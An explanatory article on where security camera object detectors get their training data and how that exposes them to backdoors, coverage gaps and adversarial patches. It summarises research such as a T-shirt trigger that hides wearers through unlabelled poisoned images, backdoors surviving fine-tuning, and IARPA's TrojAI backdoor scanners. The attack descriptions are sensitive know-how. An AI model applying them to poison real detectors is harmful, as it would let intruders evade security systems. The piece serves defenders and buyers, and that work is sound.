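# Training-data provenance in security-sensitive vision models: building a dataset or using a third-party pretrained detector

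## How a detector depends on its training data

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and lists the objects in it, giving each a position, a class name and a score. Organisations run detectors on camera footage to find people at a fence line or vehicles near a checkpoint, and some use them to look for guns. A detector's ability to recognise objects depends heavily on the images its developers trained it on, and those developers often work outside the organisation that uses it. That organisation can use a detector someone else has trained or collect and label images itself. The choice matters more in security than in sorting personal photographs, because people who want to get past a camera have a reason to look for whatever the model handles badly.

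### Boxes, scores and the threshold

*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks against detectors, represents a detector's output for an image as a set of triples (*b*, *y*, *s*). The box *b* is a rectangle, given by the position of its top-left corner, its width and its height. The class *y* comes from a list that the developers fixed before training. The confidence score *s* lies between 0 and 1. YOLO26, which the company Ultralytics released in January 2026, returns at most 300 such triples per image in its default mode. It belongs to a widely used family of detectors; Ultralytics (2026) counts more than 358 million downloads of its software package.

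A detector learns from images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and named them. During training, the model predicts the boxes and class names for an image, and a formula called the loss measures the total error in both. An optimiser then shifts the model's internal numbers, called weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers repeat this over the whole dataset many times, and each full pass is called an epoch.

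Any part of a training image without a box counts as background, and the loss goes up when the model predicts an object there. If a photograph shows an unlabelled rifle leaning against a wall, training therefore penalizes the model for detecting the rifle.

A detector may learn nothing from a labelled object if the object is very small in the image, as a person at the far end of a car park can be. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in earlier YOLO training. The software matches each labelled box to points on a coarse grid laid over the image, and a tiny box may contain no grid point, so it contributes nothing to the loss. The paper's fix treats any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long, for the matching step only. In the paper's test, this raised accuracy on small objects modestly, from 29.0 to 29.6 points.

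Whoever runs the detector sets a confidence threshold and throws away every box that scores below it. Take an invented case in which 20 people cross a camera's view in one night:

| Threshold | People found | People missed | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 | 2 | 10% | 6 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 5 | 25% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 9 | 45% | 0 |

The miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector fails to report, and a false alarm is a detection of an object that is not there. A site with a guard who can check six false alarms a night would probably use a confidence threshold of 0.3. A system that locks doors automatically might need 0.8, and its owner would have to accept missing nearly half the people. The threshold only filters boxes that the model has produced. If the model gives no box, or a score near zero, to somebody crawling under a tarpaulin, no sensible threshold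 will recover that person. Fixing this requires changing the training data or adding another sensor.

Developers usually publish a single figure that sums up performance across all thresholds. For each class, they lower the threshold step by step and plot precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) against recall (one minus the miss rate). The area under that curve is the average precision. A box counts as right when it overlaps the labelled box enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Developers usually repeat the calculation at ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, then average over those and over all classes to get mean average precision, or mAP. On COCO, a public set of labelled photographs, Jocher and colleagues report between 40.9 and 57.5 points for YOLO26, depending on the size of the model. Toasters count as much as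 people in that average because every class has equal weight, so a buyer who only wants to find people learns fairly little from mAP.

### Starting from someone else's model

Most teams start with a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large collection of images, rather than training a detector from random weights. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled images similar to those the detector will process. They mainly want to reuse the backbone, the part that turns pixels into general visual features such as edges, textures and shapes. The rest of the detector turns those features into boxes and class names.

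Before releasing YOLO26, its developers trained every size of the model for 150 epochs on Objects365, a public dataset with 365 classes, and then for between 40 and 245 epochs on COCO. In their step-by-step comparison for one of the smaller models, the Objects365 stage raised the COCO score from 47.6 to 48.0. That gain is small, but COCO has more than 118,000 labelled training images, and an organisation with only two thousand of its own would presumably gain much more from pretraining. The choice of pretraining data can also matter a good deal. Ultralytics' *Objects365 Dataset*, a documentation page, cites a 2019 result in which pretraining on Objects365 led to a COCO score of 42.0, against 36.4 for pretraining on ImageNet, an older dataset.

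A backbone can also learn without any labels. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a large recent example, a family of models from Meta. In self-supervised training, the model learns to produce consistent features for different crops of the same picture and to reconstruct the features of masked patches. The largest version has 6.7 billion weights. The team froze the backbone, keeping its weights fixed, and trained a detector on top of it that reached 66.1 mAP on COCO. An organisation that works this way trains the top layers on its own labelled boxes and leaves Meta's weights unchanged.

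An organisation broadly has three options. It can use a third-party detector as it is and inherit the class list, the training data and anything else that went into the weights. It can fine-tune one, which adds its own images but starts from inherited weights. Or it can train on its own data, though in practice this often means using its own bounding-box annotations to train a detector with a downloaded, pretrained backbone. Ultralytics' training examples load a pretrained file and recommend doing so. A team avoids inherited training data altogether only if it starts from random weights and uses no images but its own.

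### How much a buyer can find out

Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from, who handled it and what they changed. Some widely used models come with complete access to their training data, others come with no information about it, and the rest fall in between.

YOLO26 is close to the open end. Its developers name both datasets, and anyone can download them. COCO's training and validation images are about 20 gigabytes, and Objects365, which has 1.74 million training images, needs about 712 gigabytes of disk space. A buyer can look through the pictures, count how many show people at night, and check the labels. But publishing the datasets does not prove that the developers used those images, and no others, to produce the file on the buyer's disk. Retraining the model would provide some evidence, but it would be expensive and would still yield slightly different weights.

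Tracing the data behind YOLOE-26, an open-vocabulary detector built on YOLO26, also requires tracing the data behind an earlier detector that supplied some of its labels. Open-vocabulary means that users type in the classes to look for when they run the model. Jocher and colleagues trained it on Objects365 and on public photographs in which phrases are tied to regions of the image. The original annotators had left many objects unlabelled, so the team ran the earlier detector over the images with a vocabulary of 4,585 names. They added a detection as a label if its confidence was above 0.5 and its box overlapped no existing box by half or more, then trained again. This gave the largest gain of any change they made after swapping in the new backbone, 1.1 points in the model's default mode. Objects that both the annotators and the earlier detector missed were still treated as background, and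 the detector's mistakes above the confidence cut-off could become training labels.

A buyer of DINOv3 gets a description of its training data. Siméoni and colleagues started with roughly 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used the previous model, DINOv2, to group the images by visual similarity, then sampled evenly across the groups to select 1,689 million. They added images that resembled those in existing research datasets, and several public datasets in full. Meta shares the models under a licence that allows commercial but not military use, so some of the organisations most likely to want the backbone cannot use it.

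In a shorter training run, the team compared its selected mix with the raw pool. Accuracy at recognising plant and animal species rose from 70.1 to 87.0 per cent with the selected mix, but accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.8 to 87.2. A security buyer has no obvious way to tell which gain to expect on its own camera footage. The team also mentions that Instagram's content moderation had already filtered the pool for harmful material. This filtering is reasonable, but it plausibly removed some pictures of weapons and violence, and a written description doesn't let anyone count how many remain.

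With the most closed detectors, the buyer gets the product but no information about its training data. On 2 December 2026 Ultralytics launched Ultralytics VLM, a set of models that find objects from a plain-language prompt such as "person in a high-vis vest". The launch announcement covers speed, cost and availability but does not name the training images. Ultralytics did publish the data behind YOLO26, so a buyer has to ask about disclosure for each model and can infer little from a vendor's general reputation for openness.

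The announcement also promotes a workflow in which Ultralytics VLM labels customers' images, and the customers review the boxes and train a YOLO model on the result. This complicates the idea of building a dataset in-house, because an organisation can own every image, and even have filmed them all on its own site, yet still rely on a model with undisclosed training data for its labels. If its reviewers mostly correct the boxes they are shown and seldom search for missing ones, objects that the VLM misses will remain unlabelled in the dataset.

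### What the COCO classes leave out

Most detectors start from COCO pretraining, according to *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026). People are by far the most numerous objects in COCO, which helps anyone who wants a person detector. The dataset's other classes are a poor match for security work because of how its creators chose them.

In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) wanted images of common objects in everyday scenes. They compiled 272 candidate classes from an earlier dataset, lists of frequent words, and the answers of children aged 4 to 8 who were asked to name everything they could see around them. They then voted on each class, weighing how common it was, how useful in practice and how much variety it added, and dropped classes for which they could not easily gather 5,000 examples. This left 91 classes, 80 of which are in the version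 people use. The photographs came from Flickr, where amateurs share their pictures, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk spent more than 70,000 hours labelling them.

The 80 classes listed on Ultralytics' *COCO Dataset* page do not include firearms, and neither did the 272 candidates put to a vote. The closest classes to a weapon are knife, which is listed between fork and spoon, scissors and baseball bat. A detector with COCO's class list cannot label a handgun correctly. It may report nothing or assign the gun to another class, such as mobile phone or hair drier, and changing the confidence threshold will not fix this.

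The Objects365 class list includes "Gun". YOLO26 was trained for 150 epochs on Objects365 and then on COCO, which has no gun class, so the standard model cannot report guns. Some of what it learned about them may survive in the backbone, where fine-tuning could draw on it, but the published scores don't measure that. Ultralytics separately offers the versions from before the COCO stage, which can report all 365 classes and score between 16.3 and 35.8 mAP on Objects365's own validation images. Those scores are averages over all classes, so a buyer interested in guns would have to measure that class separately.

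An open-vocabulary model removes the fixed class list, so the user can simply type "handgun", but whether it finds handguns in grainy footage from a ceiling camera still depends on what its training images showed. The same is true of classes that COCO covers well. Its many thousands of people were photographed by amateurs, probably mostly at eye level and in decent light. A detector can therefore have "person" on its list and still have learned from very few examples of people seen from above, at night, or lying flat.

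### Tampering, coverage gaps and the held-out test

Two things can go wrong when an organisation did not control the training data. First, someone may have deliberately tampered with the data or the model. The usual worry is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, called the trigger, is in view. For example, a person detector might work perfectly except on people wearing one particular T-shirt. Second, even without tampering, the data may have a coverage gap, which is a kind of scene, object or behaviour that it lacks or barely contains, such as a man approaching under a cardboard box.

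Provenance helps a buyer assess both tampering and coverage, but each requires different information. To assess the risk of tampering, the buyer needs to know who handled the data and the weights, and whether anyone could have altered them along the way. To assess coverage, the buyer needs to know what the images show. A dataset can lack night scenes even if everyone who handled it was trustworthy, and a few hundred poisoned images can be present in a varied one.

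*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural trojans". These are weaknesses that a model acquires without anyone planting them, when it learns a shortcut from the data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger, without having had access to the training.

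Before relying on a detector, developers can test it on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled images kept out of training. This catches a common failure, in which a model has memorised its training images and does badly on new ones. But developers normally take the test set from the same collection as the training images, so the test can't measure how the detector performs on kinds of images missing from that collection.

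Ultralytics documents how a user who only wants to detect mobile phones can download just the COCO images that contain one, 4,803 for training and 214 for validation. A model trained on this subset never trains on a scene without a phone, and Ultralytics warns users to expect more false alarms in such scenes than after training on the full dataset. The validation score can't reveal these false alarms because every validation image also contains a phone. A camera in a corridor would probably record scenes without a phone for most of the day.

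A little arithmetic shows how far off a good score can be. Let *m* be the miss rate on scenes like those in the test, *g* the miss rate on scenes of a kind the test leaves out, and *q* the share of such scenes where the camera actually hangs. Then

overall miss rate = (1 − *q*) × *m* + *q* × *g*.

With *m* at 5 per cent, *g* at 80 per cent and *q* at 10 per cent, the overall miss rate is 12.5 per cent, two and a half times the rate measured in the test. Adding more test images from the same source gives a more precise estimate of *m* but doesn't measure *g*. Including difficult scenes helps little if they are rare. If they make up 5 images in a test of 5,000, a detector that fails on all five has its score lowered by a tenth of a percentage point, which no one reading the summary would notice.

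For a wildlife camera, the location determines *q*, and 12.5 per cent might be tolerable. At a guarded perimeter, an intruder can influence *q*. Someone who has worked out that the detector fails on a certain kind of scene can arrange to appear in one, and the relevant figure for that crossing is *g*, 80 per cent.

Backdoors make the held-out test weaker still, because the attacker also trains the model to perform well on clean images. In the standard method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains the model to minimise two losses at once: the ordinary loss on clean images with correct labels, and the loss on images that contain the trigger and carry the labels the attacker wants. An honest developer also minimises the first loss, so unless the test images happen to include the trigger, the backdoored detector can score about as well as a clean one.

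Whether an organisation trains its own detector or uses a pretrained one, it helps to film a test set on its own cameras. The footage will have the site's real lighting and angles, and staff can act out the approaches that worry them. For a buyer of a pretrained detector, this is probably the most useful single step against coverage gaps, though it can only reveal gaps in the approaches staff thought to act out. It is less likely to reveal a backdoor, because staff would have to happen upon a cue that somebody else chose.

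## A person detector that ignores one T-shirt

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used a T-shirt as the trigger for a backdoor. The shirt is blue with a cartoon bear on the front, and it cost about $3.50 from Pinduoduo, a Chinese online retailer. The team trained detectors that found people normally but returned no box for a person whose blue shirt and bear were both in view. The detectors still found people wearing the same shirt in black, yellow or red.

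### How the backdoor gets into a detector

The attack exploits the rule that any part of a training image without a box counts as background. In about 3 per cent of the training images, people in the blue shirt had no box, so the detectors learned to treat the wearer as background but learned everything else correctly. The attack required no change to the detector's code. *BadNets*, an early paper on backdoors in image models by Gu, Liu and colleagues, first published in short form in 2017, had already shown that an attacker can store the hidden behaviour entirely in the weights. The model keeps the structure that the buyer specified, so inspecting that structure does not reveal the backdoor.

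Checking the training labels by hand might not expose the backdoor either. Ma and colleagues point out that auditing is laborious because each image can contain many objects, and that a few poisoned images can be mistaken for noisy data. Unpoisoned datasets, including those used for YOLOE-26, also have many missing boxes.

An attacker who only supplies labelled images can include poisoned ones, so an organisation that trains its own detector but hires outside labellers is exposed. A contractor who trains the model, or anyone who publishes a pretrained one, can change both the images and the training procedure. The attack can also hide people other than the attacker. Ma and colleagues give the example of a company uniform as the trigger, which could make a self-driving car fail to detect everyone who wears it.

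### The filmed tests

The team tested four detectors, all several years older than YOLO26. YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. The clean training images came from PASCAL VOC, a public dataset with 20 classes.

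Volunteers wore the shirt in 19 test videos with about 11,800 frames in total. They walked along a corridor, up the ramp of an underground car park and across a basketball court with more than ten people on it. Two of the videos show an indoor crowd who did not know about the experiment. None of the wearers appeared in the training images. The frame count makes the evidence look larger than it is, because the camera recorded 60 frames a second and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The videos total a little over three minutes. Nobody was more than about 10 metres from the camera.

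The attack success rate is the share of frames in which no predicted box overlapped the wearer by at least half. The table gives the average over 16 of the videos. The mAP figures come from ordinary VOC photographs without the shirt, where a box counts as correct if its overlap is at least 0.5.

| Detector | mAP, clean model | mAP, backdoored model | Average precision for "person", clean / backdoored | Attack success rate |
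|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 89.2 / 88.7 | 97.9% |
| YOLOv4 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 89.8 / 89.9 | 98.6% |
| CenterNet | 76.5 | 76.5 | 81.3 / 82.1 | 99.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.8 | 79.8 | 83.5 / 84.6 | 94.0% |

A buyer who compared each pair of models on clean photographs would have no reason to prefer the one without the backdoor. Even the score for the person class, which a careful buyer would check separately, never fell by more than half a point.

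Ma and colleagues grouped their main videos into six kinds of scene. For the three one-stage detectors, the average success rate was above 98 per cent in 15 of the 18 combinations of detector and scene. The exceptions were the two YOLO models indoors, at 90.5 and 94.7 per cent, and CenterNet in the corridor, at 91.4 per cent. In the crowd videos, all three detectors missed the wearer in every frame. Distance and lighting mattered most, because both affect how clearly the camera records the shirt.

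The result for Faster R-CNN depends on who the attacker is. When the researchers only added poisoned images, as a dishonest data supplier could, the average success rate was 14 per cent. They attribute this to the model's training on a random selection of background regions, which means it often skips the unlabelled wearer. They reached 94 per cent only by also changing the training procedure, which a contractor or a model's publisher could do. Despite the low average for poisoned images alone, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 89 and 81 per cent of frames in two of the three attack videos at the car park entrance, probably the closest scene to a real security camera.

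The backdoor was fairly specific to the shirt. When wearers walked away from the camera, hiding the bear, the detector missed them in only 5 of 661 frames. The team also bought three blue shirts with other patterns. The detector missed their wearers in 0.4, 14.5 and 0 per cent of frames, so the second shirt partly triggered the backdoor. An owner might notice such misses, though they would look like an ordinary weakness of the model.

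### Printed patches that leave the model alone

An attacker can also hide from a detector without tampering with it. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to confuse a particular model. By 2019, researchers had hidden people from detectors with a patch on cardboard held in front of the body, and by 2020 they had done so with a patch printed on a T-shirt.

Ma and colleagues consider these patches much weaker than backdoors under real conditions. Movement, viewing angle, distance, creases in the fabric, and a change of location or wearer all reduce their effect. The attacker can't choose the pattern freely, because it depends on the model, and the result may look strange enough to attract a guard's attention. A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary garment because the model has learned to respond to it.

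This comparison relies on earlier papers that used different test footage, so it doesn't reliably measure the gap. Printed attacks have also developed since 2020. In *3D Invisible Cloak*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) designed patches for real clothes that account for wrinkles, the curve of the body, viewing angle and partial occlusion.

Building a dataset in-house does not remove the threat from patches, because they also work on models trained on untampered data. It may help a little if the organisation keeps the weights private, because the attacker then has to design the pattern using a different model, and it may not work on the organisation's. If the organisation uses an unmodified public detector, the attacker can download the same model and test patches on it directly.

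### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

An experiment by Gu and colleagues was the first to cast doubt on whether a buyer can overwrite a backdoor by fine-tuning on clean images. They trained a detector on American street signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. One version classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. When the team put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

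They then simulated a user in Sweden who downloads the American model, keeps its convolutional layers as the backbone, and retrains the final layers from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with an American model without the backdoor.

| Model retrained on Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest American model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
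| From the backdoored American model | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The sticker lowered the honestly trained model's accuracy by 2.5 points and the backdoored model's by 13.3, although the Swedish training images contained no stickers. The backdoored model was also slightly better on clean signs, so a user choosing between the two by test score would have picked it. Gu and colleagues could strengthen the surviving effect, but this reduced clean accuracy. In one strengthened version, accuracy was 45.1 per cent with the trigger and 68.3 per cent without it. A user could notice the lower clean accuracy only by comparing the model with an honestly trained one.

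The researchers found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the American model that were active only when the trigger was in the image. The same neurons responded to the trigger in the Swedish model because, in this experiment, the user had frozen the convolutional layers, so their weights could not change.

A backdoor can survive even when every weight is free to change, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a neuron's output *a* is zero unless the trigger is in view. A later layer multiplies *a* by a weight *w* and adds the result to a score *z*. During training, the optimiser changes *w* in proportion to the slope of the loss *L*:

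∂*L*/∂*w* = (∂*L*/∂*z*) × *a*

On clean images *a* is zero, so the slope is zero and those images give the optimiser no signal to change *w*. With the most common type of neuron, the same is true of the weights that feed into the neuron. In real networks, though, few neurons respond to only one thing, and fine-tuning also shifts earlier layers that the trigger's neurons depend on. A backdoor is therefore likely to weaken somewhat, but how much has to be measured by experiment.

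Ma and colleagues ran such an experiment on CenterNet. They imagined a user who downloads the backdoored model and wants it to recognise elephants and stop signs as well. They fine-tuned it on VOC photographs and several thousand examples from COCO, for 50 epochs with the reusable layers frozen and another 50 with all layers trainable. The average attack success rate fell from 99 to 79 per cent, while accuracy on the original classes stayed about the same.

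Fine-tuning may have helped more than these averages suggest, because the share of frames in which the detector misses the wearer is not the chance of getting past a camera. If a system raises an alarm whenever it detects a person in a single frame, it has to miss the intruder in every frame. Before fine-tuning, CenterNet missed the wearer in every tested frame of 12 of the 16 videos. Afterwards it did so in only 4, all filmed from within two metres. But many systems wait for several detections in a row to avoid false alarms, and a detector that misses the wearer in four frames out of five may never produce them. The experiment also covered only one detector and one choice of new classes, so 79 per cent is a poor guide to how well the attack would survive fine-tuning in another model.

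Many in-house projects download only a backbone and train the rest of the detector themselves, and there is less evidence about attacks on this setup. In *SSL-OTA*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024) tampered with a self-supervised backbone so that the finished detector would label people as dogs when a trigger was present. On one VOC dataset, the attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time with the tampered backbone and 73 per cent with a clean one. On COCO, the tampered backbone raised the success rate by about one percentage point or less. The team also poisoned the fine-tuning images in both conditions, so the study can't show whether a backdoor in the backbone alone would survive training on clean data.

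### Triggers of realistic size, position and viewpoint

A trigger in front of a security camera may appear at any distance, position or angle. Many earlier attacks were tested with a digital patch of fixed size in a fixed place. Two papers from 2026 examine the effect of varying these conditions.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) began *BadDet+* by retesting earlier attacks, and found several weaker than published results had implied. Some researchers had measured disappearance by the fall in mAP, but extra or misplaced boxes also lower mAP, even when the detector still finds the object. Dunnett and colleagues instead counted the hidden objects. On COCO, two earlier attacks hid between 29 and 44 per cent of triggered objects from two of the three detectors tested. The criticism of mAP doesn't apply to the T-shirt study, which also checked whether the detector found the wearer.

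Their own method, which requires control of the training process, hid 97 to 98 per cent of triggered objects from all three detectors. In tests on traffic signs with a digitally added trigger, it hid 93 to 98 per cent of signs, depending on the detector, when the trigger was in set positions, and 84 to 92 per cent when the positions were random. On photographs of physical signs carrying the trigger, the set-position models missed 60 to 85 per cent. This is substantially lower, but a detector that misses most of the marked signs is still dangerous.

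The attack also lowered the three detectors' scores on clean images. With the backdoor, the COCO score of DINO (a different model from Meta's DINOv3 backbone) fell from 50.4 to 44.4, and a buyer who knew the usual score might ask why. The other two detectors lost about one point, which could easily pass as a difference in training.

Dunnett and colleagues also fine-tuned the backdoored traffic-sign models on 50 or 100 clean images. In most cases the backdoor still hid more than 40 per cent of triggered objects. This supports the finding that backdoors can survive fine-tuning, but an organisation with several thousand labelled frames could probably weaken the backdoor further.

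The paper's findings partly conflict with those of Ma and colleagues on how much a dishonest data supplier can achieve. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned images alone are unreliable for making objects disappear, but the T-shirt attack needed nothing else against one-stage detectors. The triggers may explain the difference, because a shirt covers much of the torso and only had to hide people, while the BadDet+ experiments used a small coloured square to hide objects of any class. A buyer should probably worry more about whoever trained the model than about whoever supplied a small share of its images, but the T-shirt result is too strong for the buyer to dismiss the risk from the supplier.

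DETOUR, Liu and colleagues' attack, handles changes in the trigger's viewpoint as well as its size and position. The trigger is an ordinary mug photographed from many angles. The team compared DETOUR with a BadNets-style attack trained with the trigger in one corner of the image. When the trigger appeared in that corner during testing, both methods succeeded in about 94 per cent of cases, averaged over six types of attack. When the team moved the trigger across the whole image, the BadNets-style average fell to 21 per cent and DETOUR's to 91 per cent. The mug also doesn't need to be on the person. In one type of attack, a mug anywhere in the picture is meant to suppress every detection.

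Liu and colleagues pasted pictures of the mug into COCO photographs and reported no test with a real mug in front of a camera. They also used only one family of detectors. In the versions that make objects disappear, they poisoned 70 per cent of the training images, so this attack suits someone who controls the training and then publishes the model. Together, DETOUR and the filmed T-shirt are strong evidence against the claim that triggers only work in one spot, but nobody has yet shown DETOUR's 91 per cent result on live footage.

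### How likely a test is to include the trigger

Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 wears the trigger shirt, and that a buyer tests a detector on footage of 5,000 people chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them wears it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^5,000 ≈ 4.9 per cent.

About 95 tests in 100 would therefore not include the shirt. The buyer would need footage of about 300,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

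Even a test that included the shirt would probably not reveal the backdoor. If the detector normally misses 5 per cent of people, it misses about 250 of the 5,000 people in the test. One person wearing the shirt adds one more miss, which raises the miss rate by 0.02 percentage points. To find the backdoor, a reviewer would have to look through all the misses and suspect the shirt after seeing it once. The attacker, however, can trigger the backdoor at will by wearing the shirt.

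Staged tests are only a little better, since staff would still have to guess the right trigger. Walking past the camera in uniforms, high-visibility vests and other clothes common at the site would be worthwhile, because a backdoor tied to one of those could do great harm. Scanning the model for backdoors, which the TrojAI programme studied, avoids having to guess the trigger.

### Laboratory attacks and deployed cameras

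Researchers built every backdoored detector described above, and there appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using a backdoored detector against a deployed camera system. A buyer could reasonably ask whether defending against this threat is worth spending any money.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for most attacks. When this backdoor works, the system raises no alarm and stores no detection, so there may be nothing to prompt an investigation. A guard who later found the intruder on the recording would probably assume the detector had missed someone, as detectors regularly do. Few organisations would test the model with the intruder's clothes.

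Attackers have also had opportunities to tamper with pretrained models. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular site for downloading them. Of the 27 model pages they checked, 20 gave no cryptographic hash, a short code that lets users confirm that a downloaded file is the one its author published. One popular model had a hash that didn't match its file, and nobody mentioned this in the 25 comments on its page. In Keras, a widely used software library, a bug made the hash check accept any file. Gu and colleagues reported the bug, and these findings are now years old, but they show that many people downloaded models without checking them. Checking a hash can reveal a swapped file, but not a backdoor that the publisher planted.

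However, the attack takes a lot of planning. The attacker has to reach the data or the model before the buyer does, guess which organisations will use it, and hope that they don't replace it before the backdoor is useful. Someone who only wants to get past one camera can look for an approach that the detector handles badly, without tampering with anything. Performance outside the laboratory is also uncertain, as the drop on photographed signs suggests. In *Phantom*, Huo, Ran and colleagues (2026) argue that existing backdoors have limited practicality in real scenes because they depend on the features of a particular trigger, and propose using interactions between objects instead. Researchers proposing a new attack have an interest in finding the old ones weak, but Dunnett and colleagues' retests also suggest that they are.

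For a shop that counts customers with a popular public detector, a planted backdoor is probably a minor concern compared with ordinary missed detections. A border post or weapons store has more to worry about, because a capable opponent might prepare for years and need the backdoor to work only once. Such a site has good reason to find out who trained its detector and to avoid weights from unknown publishers. It also shouldn't rely on that detector alone to raise an alarm, and could add a motion sensor that responds to anything warm, including a person wearing the T-shirt.

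## Inspecting a finished model: the TrojAI programme

A buyer who can't see a detector's training data may still have the finished model. Any backdoor is in the model's weights, so in principle software could find it. A US research programme, TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), spent several years testing how well this works.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026. The programme's web page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to class anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

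IARPA concentrated on finished models because large public datasets are impractical to monitor and many developers build on models they find online.

### Sealed tests at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, trained the models for the programme's tests, 19,264 in total, about half of them backdoored. The models included image classifiers, language models and programs that detect malware. Only 918 were object detectors, which NIST used in rounds 10 (2022) and 13 (2023) of the contest.

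In each round, NIST published some of the models and revealed which ones had backdoors. Teams led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International used these examples to build scanners, programs that take a model and return a probability that it is backdoored. The teams sent their scanners to NIST, which ran them on hidden models using machines cut off from the internet. NIST held back a third set of models to check whether teams were adjusting their scanners to the hidden set through repeated submissions.

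For round 10, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) provided 144 detectors trained on COCO, half of which had a backdoor. The triggers in the object-detection rounds were small polygons that NIST added to the images digitally. Depending on the model, a trigger could make the detector mislabel an object, miss it, report an object that wasn't there, or draw the box in the wrong place.

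NIST first scored the scanners with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A scanner that gave a clean model a 1.0 probability of containing a backdoor was penalised far more than one that gave it 0.9, although a buyer would probably reject the model in both cases. Teams learned to move extreme probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without making them better at finding backdoors. The programme therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

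To draw this curve, an evaluator moves the scanner's cut-off from strict to lenient and, at each setting, plots the share of backdoored models the scanner catches against the share of clean models it wrongly flags (the false positive rate). The area under the curve is the chance that the scanner gives a higher score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A scanner that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

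ROC-AUC is a fair way to rank scanners, but a buyer has to pick one cut-off and accept its errors. Two scanners with the same ROC-AUC can catch very different numbers of backdoors when the buyer will tolerate only a few false positives.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis, one of the two main approaches the teams developed, searches for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model on any images.

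A method from the University of California San Diego looks for a trace that a backdoor might leave in the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. Suppose a backdoor sends every image with the trigger to the class "bus". The model must then classify a much wider range of features as "bus" than as any other class. In most common designs, the features entering the last layer are never negative, so the row for "bus" tends to have unusually large positive weights. The method adds up the weights in each row and applies a standard statistical test for a single outlier among the sums.

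Other methods learn the trace from examples. Reese and colleagues describe a linear one that works as follows:

1. Write all the model's weights out as one long list, put each layer on a common scale, and subtract the weights of a reference model.
2. Check how well each weight, taken alone, separates the clean example models from the backdoored ones, and keep the best 1,000.
3. Fit a formula that turns those 1,000 numbers, *t*, into a probability:

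*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*t* + *b*))

Here *w* and *b* are values fitted to the examples. Once they are fixed, scanning another model takes very little time.

This method had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 on the round 10 detectors and 0.52 on the round 13 detectors, which is barely better than guessing. Round 10 used two detector designs, all trained on COCO, so the backdoors probably left similar traces. Round 13 used more designs and several datasets. Larger models also have more weights that the main task hardly uses, and a backdoor can spread across them.

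The subtraction in step 1 works best when the seller fine-tuned a public model and the buyer has the original. NIST made its object detectors by fine-tuning public models, which probably helped the scanners. Models trained from random weights are harder to compare, because two models that behave alike can store the same features in different orders. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them partly solves this. Sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of small networks that classify handwritten digits.

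The main obstacle for an ordinary buyer is obtaining the collection of clean and backdoored example models that the method needs. These must resemble the model under inspection, and nobody supplies them with a commercial detector. An organisation could train its own examples, but one with the images and computing power to train dozens of detectors could also train the detector it wants to use.

### Searching for the trigger

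Trigger inversion, the other main approach, tries to reconstruct the trigger. It requires the model's weights and a few clean images. In the usual version, the scanner places an artificial patch on an image *x*:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *p*

The mask *m* sets which pixels the patch covers, and *p* sets its colours. The scanner then adjusts both to minimise

*L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) + Σ*m*

The first term is small when the model *f* assigns the altered image to a chosen class *y*. The second is the total area of the mask, so it favours small patches. The calculation resembles training, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the image changes.

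Almost any model will misclassify an image if the patch is large enough to cover the object. If a very small patch has this effect on many different images, someone may have trained the model to respond to it. Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct such a patch, was arguably the most successful approach in the contest, with acceptable results in more than half the rounds. The buyer's staff can also check the result by printing the reconstructed patch and holding it in front of a camera, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

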